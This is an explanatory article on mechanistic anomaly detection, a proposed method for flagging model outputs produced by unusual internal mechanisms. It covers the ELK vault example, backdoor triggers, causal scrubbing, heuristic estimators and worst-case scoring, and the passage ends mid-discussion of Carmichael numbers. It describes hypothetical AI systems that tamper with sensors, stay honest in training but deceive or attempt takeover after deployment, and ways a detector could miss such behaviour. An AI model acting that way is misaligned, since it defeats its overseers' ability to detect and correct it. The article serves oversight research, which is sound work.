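# Mechanistic anomaly detection: overseeing a model without locating its goals

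## What the method detects, and two pictures of a trained agent

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed technique for overseeing machine-learning models. A detector flags an output when the internal process that produced it differs from the processes the model uses on inputs that people already trust. The operator does not need to understand the unusual process or know beforehand what misbehavior would look like. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on AI safety theory, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with his colleague Mark Xu. Other groups have since built detectors for image classifiers and language models. The technique is of interest largely because it does not require anyone to find out what the model is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything.

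### The diamond in the vault

The usual illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published a year before the technique was proposed. The paper describes a vault that guards a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for a person to operate. A learned predictor takes the current camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the cameras would then record. A search procedure tries many candidate sequences, and the vault executes one whose predicted footage people like.

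Two very different futures produce the same footage. In one, the diamond stays on its pedestal and the cameras film it. In the other, the diamond is gone, but someone has tampered with the cameras so that they still show it. A person who sees only the predicted footage cannot tell these futures apart, and nothing in the search favors the first over the second. Researchers call the second case measurement tampering, meaning that the sensors or reports look good without the good outcome they are there to track.

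The predictor's own computation, though, should differ between the two cases. To predict what the camera will show once tampering has stopped it from filming the room, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues write that the model "knows" about the tampering. The quotation marks are sensible, since the argument requires only that the information be present in the model, not that the model have a mental life. Getting a model to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the problem to "straightforward" questions, those with an unambiguous right answer that the model knows.

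One approach is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it on questions easy enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues explain that this may fail because training might produce either of two reporters that fit the labels. The direct translator expresses the predictor's internal state in human terms, while the human simulator works out what a human would conclude from watching the video. As long as the human labelers are right about every training example, the two reporters give identical answers on all of them. Their answers differ only in the one case that matters, when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice.

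Christiano's 2022 proposal does without a reporter. It starts with situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and identifies the reason, inside the model, why it appears. This is treated as the normal reason. When the diamond appears again on a new input, the method checks whether the same reason is at work. The method doesn't ask the model questions, so researchers don't have to train a reporter and worry about which one they got. But it provides much less information. A full solution to ELK would answer a range of questions, whereas a detector only raises an alarm or doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) presents the two as alternatives, in which researchers can either try to extract reliable output or settle for a warning that the output they have is unreliable.

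### The task, stated exactly

ARC's abstract version starts with a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$, which combines a model with some property of its output. In the vault, $f(x)$ could be the degree to which the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Next comes a dataset $D$ on which $f$ varies about its mean, $\mathbb{E}_D[f]$. Then a new input $x^*$ arrives. The task is to determine how much of the deviation

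$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

comes from the reasons that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much comes from new ones.

A toy example, far simpler than any real network, illustrates the question. Let $f(x) = a(x) + b(x)$. Across $D$, the term $a$ varies between −1 and 1 and averages zero, while $b$ is always zero. Suppose a new input gives $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. The output, 3, is larger than any in $D$, but it comes entirely from $a$, as outputs in $D$ do. A second input gives $a = 0$ and $b = 3$. The output is again 3, but it now comes entirely from $b$. A third input, with $a = -2.5$ and $b = 3$, is the hardest to catch because its output is 0.5, which is within the normal range, so someone who monitored only the value of $f$ would see nothing odd. A good detector should flag the second and third inputs and pass the first.

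Real networks do not divide neatly into two terms, as ARC concedes. The proposal therefore depends heavily on a workable notion of a "reason", which ARC hopes to get from explanations of a model's behavior in terms of its weights. It also depends on a notion of mechanism, meaning the part of a network's computation that accounts for a given output. Researchers disagree about how finely to divide a network into mechanisms. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), this division is the main thing MAD still needs, because a detector's builders must be confident about what counts as one mechanism, though the detector may not need a deep description of what each mechanism does.

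Later work calls $D$ the trusted set. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), a defender receives a trained network, with no information about how it was trained, and a set of samples on which the network is known to behave normally. The defender must decide, for each input, whether the output arose from mechanisms consistent with that set or from mechanisms absent from it. This replaces ARC's "how much" with a yes-or-no decision, though in practice the detector still computes a score and someone picks a threshold.

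Calling the set "trusted" assumes that the model behaves acceptably on it and does so for acceptable reasons. Ordinary quality control can check the first assumption. The second is harder to check, but it matters because the trusted set alone defines what counts as normal. If a good share of the vault's trusted examples contained undetected tampering, tampering would be one of the normal reasons for a diamond to appear. The set may also have to be narrow, because people can vouch only for cases they understand. In the 2023 work on quirky language models, the researchers fitted their detector only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, because in practice the easy cases may be the only ones anyone can trust.

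ARC suggests responding to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that triggered the alarm, but cautions that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be a catastrophe. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a less drastic use, in which people investigate or discard anomalous training signals before a model learns from them.

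### Unusual inputs, unusual outputs, unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection is an old industrial practice. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu illustrated it with a factory that makes widgets. The owner cannot say what makes a widget bad but believes that the average widget is good, so the factory measures every widget and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the mean on a couple of measurements. This works as long as bad widgets differ in something the factory can measure. The same approach may fail in the vault, because a competent thief makes sure that every sensor reads as it should. MAD instead looks for anomalies in the process that produced the readings.

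Process, input and output can each be unusual while the other two are not, or nearly so. Xu's example of an unusual input is a pair of numbers larger than any a model met in training. If the model adds them with the algorithm it has always used, a detector should stay quiet. For an unusual output, suppose the vault's predictor forecasts an empty pedestal, which it has hardly ever done, because the plan under consideration lets a thief walk out in full view of working cameras. The forecast is rare and unwelcome, but the predictor reached it in the normal way, by working out what is in the room and what light from it will reach the lens. (Nobody needs a detector for this plan anyway. A person who looks at the footage will reject it.)

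MAD exists for the remaining case, which Keenan and colleagues illustrate with an image classifier that outputs "airplane". On most images it does so because the picture has the features of an airplane. On a few it does so because someone has added a small checkerboard pattern, which the classifier has learned to treat as sufficient. These pictures look almost ordinary and the label is a common one, but the classifier reaches it through a different mechanism.

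ARC distinguishes detecting unusual mechanisms from detecting odd inputs, because a model may handle a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. The unusual mechanism in this example does depend on something in the input, the checkerboard. But a system that monitored only inputs would have to distinguish the checkerboard from the many other small irregularities in photographs that don't matter, and the information needed to do that can only come from the model.

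### Backdoors, and how to score a detector

The checkerboard is an example of a backdoor, a behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Most of the experiments use backdoors because researchers can plant one in an afternoon and know exactly which inputs set it off. They cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own, as Keenan and colleagues note. ARC recommended backdoors in 2022 as the cleanest setting in which two qualitatively different mechanisms produce the same behavior.

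ARC also distinguished two easily confused tasks. In the first, someone receives a model and has to say whether it contains a backdoor, without ever seeing the trigger. In the second, they also see the triggered input and only have to recognize it as an attack. MAD is the second task, which ARC expected to be "radically easier".

A planted trigger is still artificial, and ARC listed more natural pairs for a detector to separate. For example, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but represent the character as ignorant or lying. The text may be identical either way. A detector that separates checkerboards from airplanes but fails on pairs like this has made little progress towards handling the vault example.

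Most experiments report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two anomalous inputs score 9 and 4, and three normal inputs score 5, 3 and 1, the detector ranks five of the six anomalous-normal pairs correctly, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The measure is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector with a high AUROC catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 2% of normal inputs at the chosen threshold. Out of a million inputs, it catches 90 anomalies and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 220 is real.

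Detection also depends on how many inputs the detector receives at once. An online detector evaluates each input as it arrives, which an operator needs to stop an action before it happens. An offline detector evaluates a batch of unlabeled inputs together. This is easier because fifty inputs that resemble one another inside the model, and resemble nothing in the trusted set, stand out as a group, while the first of them alone may not.

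### A goal slot, or a bundle of heuristics

The vault's predictor only forecasts footage, but most worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions. The natural question about an agent is what it is trying to achieve. The answer may depend on how training has organized the agent internally, and there are two rather different pictures of that organization.

Joe Carlsmith described both pictures in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. On what he calls the clean picture, an agent's cognition divides into a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine. The slot holds what the agent pursues, and the engine is everything else, including a model of the world, a capacity for means-end reasoning, and assorted skills. If the content of the slot changes, the same engine pursues the new target. On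 the messy picture, apparent goal-pursuit comes from a tangle of locally activated heuristics, impulses and desires, and nobody can draw a firm line between the agent's final goals, its subgoals, its abilities and its beliefs.

Either kind of agent could guard the vault. The first stores the target "the cameras show a diamond" in an identifiable place and works out every plan from it, so replacing the target with "the diamond is in the vault" would change all its plans together. The second follows rules. One rule locks the inner gate when the door opens at night, and another adjusts the camera when the picture blurs, until the picture is sharp and has a diamond in it. This agent could also tamper with a camera if the blur rule fired in a situation that training never covered, but no place in the network would hold "deceive the owner" or any other purpose.

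*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes a similar idea about people. In this theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, human values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that are active in particular contexts. For example, if someone enjoys a friend's smile, the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of telling a joke, have more influence the next time a friend is around.

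Carlsmith thinks of the two pictures as ends of a spectrum, suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle, and leaves open where AI systems will fall. Explicit reasoning about means and ends helps a system handle tasks it has never seen, and people want systems that can do that. But a mind with limited resources that works in a limited range of situations often does better with rules of thumb. In his example, a bond trader with the right instincts outperforms a colleague who reasons out every trade, but those instincts would mislead the trader in cryptocurrency markets.

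Pope and Nora Belrose take a much firmer position in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They call the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental "goal realism", and defend the opposite view, "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns many contextually activated heuristics and observers talk of its goal as a way to classify the resulting behavior. They argue against the slot mainly on grounds of efficiency. An engine that could serve any goal would have to store information that is useless for the goal it has, and forgo shortcuts available to a specialized system, so training is unlikely to produce one. This is a decent argument against complete separation, but it is weaker against partial separation, which is all that Carlsmith's case for general-purpose reasoning would need.

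### What a goal-reader needs, and what MAD leaves out

The clearest example of a method that depends on the goal slot is John Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search", from his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the AI has an internal concept corresponding to something people would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, and that training has given it a general-purpose internal search process that someone can point at different targets. Given both, and very good interpretability tools, people could find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's target. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* describes a project that set out to try this, and says the first practical problem was finding which parts of the agent parametrize the search. If the agent is a bundle of heuristics, no part does, so there is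 no goal slot to rewire or read.

Wentworth saw that the assumption might fail. His reply was that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous in the first place, if such search turns out to be necessary for dangerous intelligence. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted the assumption for the systems that matter, because search is computationally expensive next to heuristics. A model might well compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but most of the work would lie in whatever proposed those plans, and retargeting the final choice would leave that part alone. (In one small reinforcement-learning agent, the project behind *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* failed to locate any goal-directed reasoning to retarget and found only partly retargetable reflexes.)

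Someone who finds a goal slot and reads it correctly can still be wrong about how the system will behave. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for a number of operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The objective is explicit in the code. They argue that, given more and more candidate plans, the system would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than become a cunning minimizer of lawsuits. This is a thought experiment, so it shows only that a system's overall behavior can differ from its explicit inner objective.

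The definition of MAD doesn't mention goals. It refers only to a model, a property of its output, a trusted set and a new input, and it is the same whether the output comes from a planner consulting its target or a rule about blurry pictures. ARC clearly had messy systems in mind as well as tidy ones, since it allows in its proposal that a model may be "full of heuristics" and that a thousand of them might contribute to a single regularity.

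So far, though, this independence belongs only to the definition. A working detector may not share it, and each picture of the agent gives a reason for doubt. Take a model with a stable hidden goal, such as ARC's example of a video predictor that wants paperclips. It predicts accurately throughout training because accuracy keeps it in service, and after deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The goal and the parts of the network involved are the same before and after, so the detector has to pick up a subtler change: in training the outputs vary with the model's beliefs about the video while the decision to be honest stays fixed, and later they vary with strategy. ARC states this as a hope. If the agent is instead a bundle of heuristics, the risk is false alarms. Many harmless rules will never have fired on the trusted set, and when one of them does fire, it is new in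 the same sense as tampering. If MAD can work without locating the model's goals, a detector should catch the paperclip model when it turns and should not flag most of those harmless rules, but the definition guarantees neither.

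## Defining a normal reason by an explanation

A detector cannot compare reasons until its builders define what a reason is. ARC distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why the vault's predictor so often forecasts a diamond on its pedestal. The teleological explanation is that people trained the predictor to match real footage, in which diamonds stay put. This is true but doesn't help detection, because a predictor that matches real footage will match tampered footage too. MAD needs a mechanistic explanation, an account of why these particular weights, run on this distribution of inputs, give this pattern of outputs. Such an account can leave out the training history, since the weights alone determine what the network computes.

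Two predictors may make identical forecasts that have quite different explanations. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic units that persist over time, with the diamond as one of them. A more elaborate one might simulate photons reflecting off atoms, so that the diamond's persistence follows only indirectly from the physics. In both cases there is something to explain, because perhaps a million random pixels would never form the very particular arrangement that shows a diamond, consistently across several camera angles and with hardly any change from frame to frame.

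ARC considers an unusually skilled robber who removes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a replica that matches it down to the position of every atom, so the footage does not change. The normal reason why the atoms stay in place is that they sit in a potential well deep enough to hold them against small disturbances. The robbery is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survives only because the robber engineered it to. The normal explanation therefore fails, even though nobody could tell the replica from the original. ARC suggests that if a robber's action leaves the diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason, people might as well define that action as not stealing the diamond. This sets a high standard for the explanation, which would have to be exact enough for a program to check it on a new input.

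### A subgraph without labels

One proposal comes from interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, imagines a very simple predictor that first computes its best guess about the room, then turns that guess into a camera image. The guess can be that the diamond is safe, that it is gone and a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, or that it is gone and the pedestal is visibly empty. The first two guesses lead to the same image. A researcher who studies the network only on inputs without tampering will work out what some parts do and see others that never seem to matter. On an input with a screen, the familiar parts no longer account for the image. The researcher can see that an unfamiliar part had a large effect, even if they don't know what it does.

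Jenner points out that this procedure never uses the researcher's understanding of the familiar parts. It needs only a subgraph, a selection of the network's components and connections that suffices to reproduce the output on trusted inputs. The detector flags a new input if the subgraph does not reproduce the network's output on it. Researchers can therefore skip the most laborious step in interpretability, turning a list of components into something a person can follow, and can use explanations that no person could follow.

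Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests whether a subgraph suffices to explain a behavior. If an explanation treats part of a network as irrelevant to the behavior, then replacing that part's activations (the numbers it computes) with those from another input should leave the behavior intact. The experimenter makes many such replacements and measures how much of the behavior survives. If much of it disappears, the explanation has left out something important. To build a detector, one would search for a subgraph that passes this test on the trusted set, then repeat the replacements on each new input, again drawing the substitute activations from trusted inputs. The detector would flag an input if the result were much worse than on the trusted set.

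The toy function $f(x) = a(x) + b(x)$, where $b$ is zero on every trusted input, illustrates the test. The subgraph needs only $a$. The test overwrites $b$ with its value on whichever trusted input the experimenter draws, and that value is always zero.

| New input | Actual output | Output after overwriting $b$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 3$, $b = 0$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $a = 0$, $b = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
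| $a = -2.5$, $b = 3$ | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3 |

The detector passes the first input because the subgraph limits which parts may contribute but not how much they contribute. It flags the other two inputs.

In their interview, Filan asked Xu about a harder case, an AI that checks the date each day, behaves well if it is before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over. Training stops at day 40. The AI runs the same check before and after day 50, so it is not obvious that its mechanism has changed. Xu replied that any argument for why the AI behaves well in training must contain the lemma that the date is always before day 50. On day 50 the lemma is false, so the explanation no longer applies.

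Resampling should lead to the same conclusion without anyone writing down a lemma. Since the result of the check never varies on trusted inputs, the experimenter can replace it with the result from another trusted input without changing anything. The smallest sufficient subgraph therefore leaves it out. On day 50, the overwritten network receives a "true" from some earlier day and behaves well, while the real one does not, and this difference exposes the anomaly. Xu conceded a drawback, which is that the method treats everything that was constant in training this way. A model that had never been given a date in 2024 could be flagged on the first day of that year.

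The subgraph has to be the smallest one that suffices on trusted inputs because the whole network also suffices on them, and on every other input, so it would never flag anything. A useful search has to trade size against accuracy, and Jenner acknowledges that it is hard in practice to choose which subgraphs to search over and to search them efficiently. If the components are so coarse that the same ones handle real diamonds and pictures of diamonds on screens, a subgraph that reproduces the output for one may also reproduce it for the other, and the detector would then fail to flag the pictures.

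Keenan and colleagues define normality by how well the trusted samples explain an output, and treat the output as anomalous when those samples fail to explain it. They measure this with influence functions, which estimate how the output on one input would change if training gave slightly more weight to another sample. An output has a normal reason if its connection to the trusted samples is strong enough, whichever components carry that connection, so the method doesn't need to select parts of the network.

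### Estimates that presume independence

ARC's own candidate for an explanation resembles a mathematical proof but requires less certainty. Nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights give rise to object permanence. But mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they cannot prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to put this kind of reasoning into a form a computer could evaluate.

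Their opening example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability of roughly $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability $1/(\ln N)^2$, and there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs up to $N$. Nobody has proved that the two are close to independent. But without any information about how they are related, assuming independence is better than making no estimate, and anyone who finds a connection can revise the result. For example, if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other known corrections lower the estimate, so the net increase is about 30%.

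A correction can also wreck an estimate. The same reasoning predicts about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs in which $x$ and $x+1$ are both prime. Then someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and every pair after 2 and 3 disappears. In general, the presumption of independence is the default

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

which stands until an argument shows that $X$ and $Y$ are correlated. Christiano and colleagues call a program that works this way a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess in light of those arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, has nothing to offer until it receives a complete proof.

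The same default works inside a neural network, where the quantities are activations and the connections between them run through the weights. A single small layer is enough to show how. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The layer computes

$$u = z_1 + z_2, \qquad v = 1 + z_2, \qquad y = uv.$$

What is the average output? The mean of $u$ is 0 and the mean of $v$ is 1, so the presumption of independence gives $0 \times 1 = 0$. But $u$ and $v$ both contain $z_2$, and this gives them a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here $\mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = \mathrm{Var}(z_2) = 1$, and so

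$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = 0 + 1 = 1,$$

which is the exact answer. A similar rule gives the variance of the output:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(u,v)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)\,\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \mathrm{Var}(u)\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(u)\,\mathbb{E}[v]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v)\,\mathbb{E}[u]^2.$$

With $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 2$ and $\mathrm{Var}(v) = 1$, this comes to $1 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5$, which is also exact. The rule requires $u$ and $v$ to be jointly normal, and they are in this layer because each is a sum of normal variables. But $y$ is not normal, so the rule would give only an estimate for a second layer that used $y$ as an input. Christiano and colleagues call the procedure covariance propagation. It passes means, variances and covariances forward from layer to layer and treats more complicated interactions as absent when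 there is no information about them.

Tracking the covariance of every pair of activations takes a lot of compute in a large network, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the network's size. A faster version tracks only a given list of pairs and sets every other covariance to zero. The list is the argument, in the sense that it changes the estimate. If it omits the pair $(u,v)$, the estimated mean of $y$ falls back to 0. The covariance between $u$ and $v$ is thus the reason the layer's output averages 1, and we can identify this reason without knowing what $z_2$ stands for.

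Someone could also feed the layer a few thousand random inputs and observe that the output averages about 1. Christiano and colleagues agree that sampling can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because it cannot miss a correlation. But sampling would work equally well on a circuit scrambled beyond recognition, and it doesn't explain why the average is about 1. This is a serious problem for MAD, because the detector has to determine which parts of an explanation still operate on a new input, and a sample average has no parts to check.

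The trouble with the short list is that it can produce nonsense. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three quantities, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = 0.9$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = 0.9$ but leaves out the pair $(X,Z)$, which therefore counts as zero. The estimated variance of $X - 2Y + Z$ is then

$$1 + 4 + 1 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,$$

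and no variance can be negative. In this case there is a good repair. If $X$ and $Z$ both follow $Y$ closely, a sensible guess for their covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which brings the variance up to 0.42. For interactions among more quantities, they knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, among them that its estimates add up as expectations do and that it respects proofs, and they knew of no estimator with all six. Their extension of covariance propagation to interactions of higher order fails only on respect for proofs, as when it assigns a negative value to a square.

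That failure could badly hurt a detector, because ARC's method scores a new input by leaving out parts of an explanation and recomputing how much the rest explains, and leaving out a covariance is what produced the −1.2 above. In its 2022 proposal, ARC was working on backdoor detection in models where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training set, a restricted case that avoids some of this trouble. ARC also thought causal scrubbing could plausibly replace heuristic arguments in this role, and expected the two to run into similar difficulties.

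### Scoring an input by the worst plausible case

Suppose an explanation is available, though whether anyone can find one efficiently is a separate, open question. Flagging only the inputs that the explanation does not cover can let tampering through. Even if no trusted example contains tampering, the model may assign it a small probability on those inputs, and the best explanation of the model's forecasts will then include tampering as one of many mechanisms. These mechanisms are unlabeled, so nobody knows which one to remove by hand.

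ARC responds with a worst-case rule. The operator assumes only that bad reasons account for a small share of the behavior on the trusted set, and then considers every way in which the bad reasons could be hiding within a share of that size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Explain why the behavior occurs on the trusted set $D$. In the simplest case the explanation consists of $N$ separate reasons, which produce the behavior with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and never operate together.
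2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of the behavior on $D$ that could come from bad reasons.
3. Call a set $S$ of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behavior on $D$, and keep every such set.
4. On the new input $x^*$, work out how much of the behavior each plausibly good set explains, and take the smallest of these amounts as the score.

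In symbols, the score is

$$\min_{S} \; \mathrm{explained}(S, x^*) \quad \text{over all } S \text{ with} \quad \sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k,$$

where $\mathrm{explained}(S, x^*)$ is the fraction of the behavior on $x^*$ that comes from reasons in $S$. A low score means that some plausible account of the good reasons leaves this input unexplained. ARC would then conservatively treat the diamond as appearing safe for an abnormal reason.

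If the operator chose $\varepsilon$ correctly, the set of all truly good reasons covers at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behavior, so it is one of the plausibly good sets over which the rule takes the minimum. On an input where the diamond appears only because of tampering, that set explains nothing, so the minimum is zero. In this simple setting, the rule therefore cannot miss an input that depends entirely on bad reasons, but it is less accurate about good reasons.

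Five reasons are enough to show both effects. Suppose the diamond appears safe on every trusted input, and the second column below gives each reason's share. The descriptions are for the reader, since the detector would have only the shares.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share on $D$ | $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | pass | pass | pass |
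| The outer lock holds | 0.30 | pass | pass | pass |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.09 | pass | pass | pass |
| The inner gate traps the thief | 0.009 | pass | pass | flag |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.001 | pass | flag | flag |

With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a plausibly good set must account for at least 0.995 of the behavior. The full set of five reasons qualifies, and so does the set without tampering, which accounts for 0.999. A set without the inner gate accounts for at most 0.991, so it doesn't qualify, and leaving out any of the more common reasons lowers the share further. Tampering is therefore the only reason a plausibly good set can omit, so an input that depends on tampering scores 0 and an input that depends on any other reason scores 1.

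With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold falls to 0.99. A set that omits the inner gate now qualifies, at 0.991, and a set that omits both the gate and tampering just qualifies, at 0.99. The detector therefore flags both the gate and tampering. Among 1,000 new inputs with the same mix of reasons as $D$, it would raise ten alarms on average, nine of them about a gate that worked as intended. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the detector misses tampering instead. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, no set that omits tampering qualifies, since 0.999 is below the required 0.9995, so the detector never raises an alarm.

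The rule can leave out reasons that together account for up to $\varepsilon$ of the behavior on $D$, and it leaves out whichever matter most on the new input. When a single reason is at work, the rule flags the input exactly when that reason's share of the behavior on $D$ is no more than $\varepsilon$. It would therefore flag a behavior spread evenly over $1/\varepsilon$ or more reasons every time, which is a worry for any model that is a bundle of heuristics. When several reasons contribute, the score can fall between 0 and 1. If the lock and the tampering each account for half of the behavior on some input, the score at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ is 0.5, and someone has to decide whether that is low enough to act on. If the gate and the tampering each account for half, the score at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 0, because the rule can leave out both.

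In the table, any value of $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 up to just below 0.009 gives perfect results. An operator who saw only the five shares couldn't know this, because they couldn't tell from the figure 0.009 that it was harmless. The operator has to choose $\varepsilon$ by judging how much bad behavior could have got into the trusted set. Xu gave Filan a rough way to judge this. If a million trusted samples contain no disaster, disasters on inputs of that kind can't be much more common than one in a million. This supports a very small $\varepsilon$, as long as the people who checked the samples would have noticed a disaster. To illustrate the procedure, Xu used a threshold of 99.9% of the variance in the model's behavior on the training set, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001.

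### Why the parts must behave like terms in a sum

Real explanations will not split neatly into separate reasons, so in general ARC replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations. A sub-explanation includes only some of the full explanation's mechanisms, and it is plausibly good if it still explains a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behavior on $D$. For example, in covariance propagation a sub-explanation could be a shorter list of covariances to track.

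A great deal now depends on what may count as a sub-explanation. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, and wants to rule out anything like training a classifier that is free to sort individual cases into good and bad. To see why, take an utterly ordinary input on which the outer lock holds, and suppose that any sorting rule at all could serve as a sub-explanation. One such rule accepts every case except those exactly like this one. It covers practically all of the behavior on $D$, so it is plausibly good, and it explains nothing on the input in question. The score is therefore zero. A rule of this kind exists for any input, so the detector would flag everything. (ARC describes the danger the other way round, as always being able to find a plausibly good reason that does explain a given case. That would be the result of taking the most generous sub-explanation. Since the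 rule takes the least generous one, the damage runs towards false alarms.)

Picking terms from a sum prevents this because each term is either kept on every input or left out on every input. Leaving out the lock on this input therefore means leaving it out on all the trusted inputs where it kept the diamond safe. Doing so loses 0.30 of the behavior, sixty times the loss allowed at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Tampering raises the alarm because few trusted inputs share its mechanism, while ordinary inputs don't because many trusted inputs share theirs.

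This protection depends on how the explanation is divided into terms. Suppose an explanation splits the outer lock into a hundred mechanisms, perhaps one for each way of forcing a lock, each with a share of 0.003. Each mechanism then fits within a budget of 0.005, and the detector flags the lock whenever it holds. If an explanation instead combines the inner gate and the tampering into one mechanism with a share of 0.01, that mechanism exceeds the budget. No plausibly good sub-explanation can then leave it out, so the detector doesn't flag tampering. The network and its outputs are the same in all these cases, so the verdict changes only because the explanation is divided differently.

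Christiano and colleagues offer a partial remedy for too much splitting, although they devised it for a different problem. Anyone can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by trying each of its $2^n$ possible inputs, but this is a terrible explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with $2^n$ small coincidences. They suggest judging an explanation $\pi$ of a phenomenon $\varphi$ by something like

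$$\log \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|,$$

where the first term measures how likely the phenomenon seems once the explanation is known, and $|\pi|$ is the explanation's length. A hundred separate entries for the lock would add length without making the diamond's survival any less surprising, so this score would favor a single entry. They doubt that the formula is right as it stands, since length is only a crude measure of how many coincidences an explanation contains. For MAD it has the further drawback that lumping also makes an explanation shorter, so a penalty on length could favor the very merger that hides tampering behind the gate.

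## Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Even if an explanation is perfectly divided into mechanisms, a detector must still determine which mechanism produced each new output. It should also need only about as much computation as the model, or it would be impractical to run on everything the model does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that this is always possible. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a counterexample, and the closest he comes is an example from number theory.

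### Two ways to pass Fermat's test

Fermat's test is a quick check on whether a number $n$ is prime. For a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$, $n$ passes if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Primes always pass, and nearly all other numbers fail after a try or two. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every choice of $a$.

The smallest Carmichael number is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. Fermat discovered that if $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. For the prime factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. (If one of the primes divides $a$, both remainders are 0.) Hence $a^{561}$ and $a$ also leave the same remainder on division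 by 561, so 561 passes. In general, a number $n$ passes for every $a$ when no prime divides it twice and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A Carmichael number meets this condition through a set of coincidences, while a prime meets it trivially because its only prime factor is itself.

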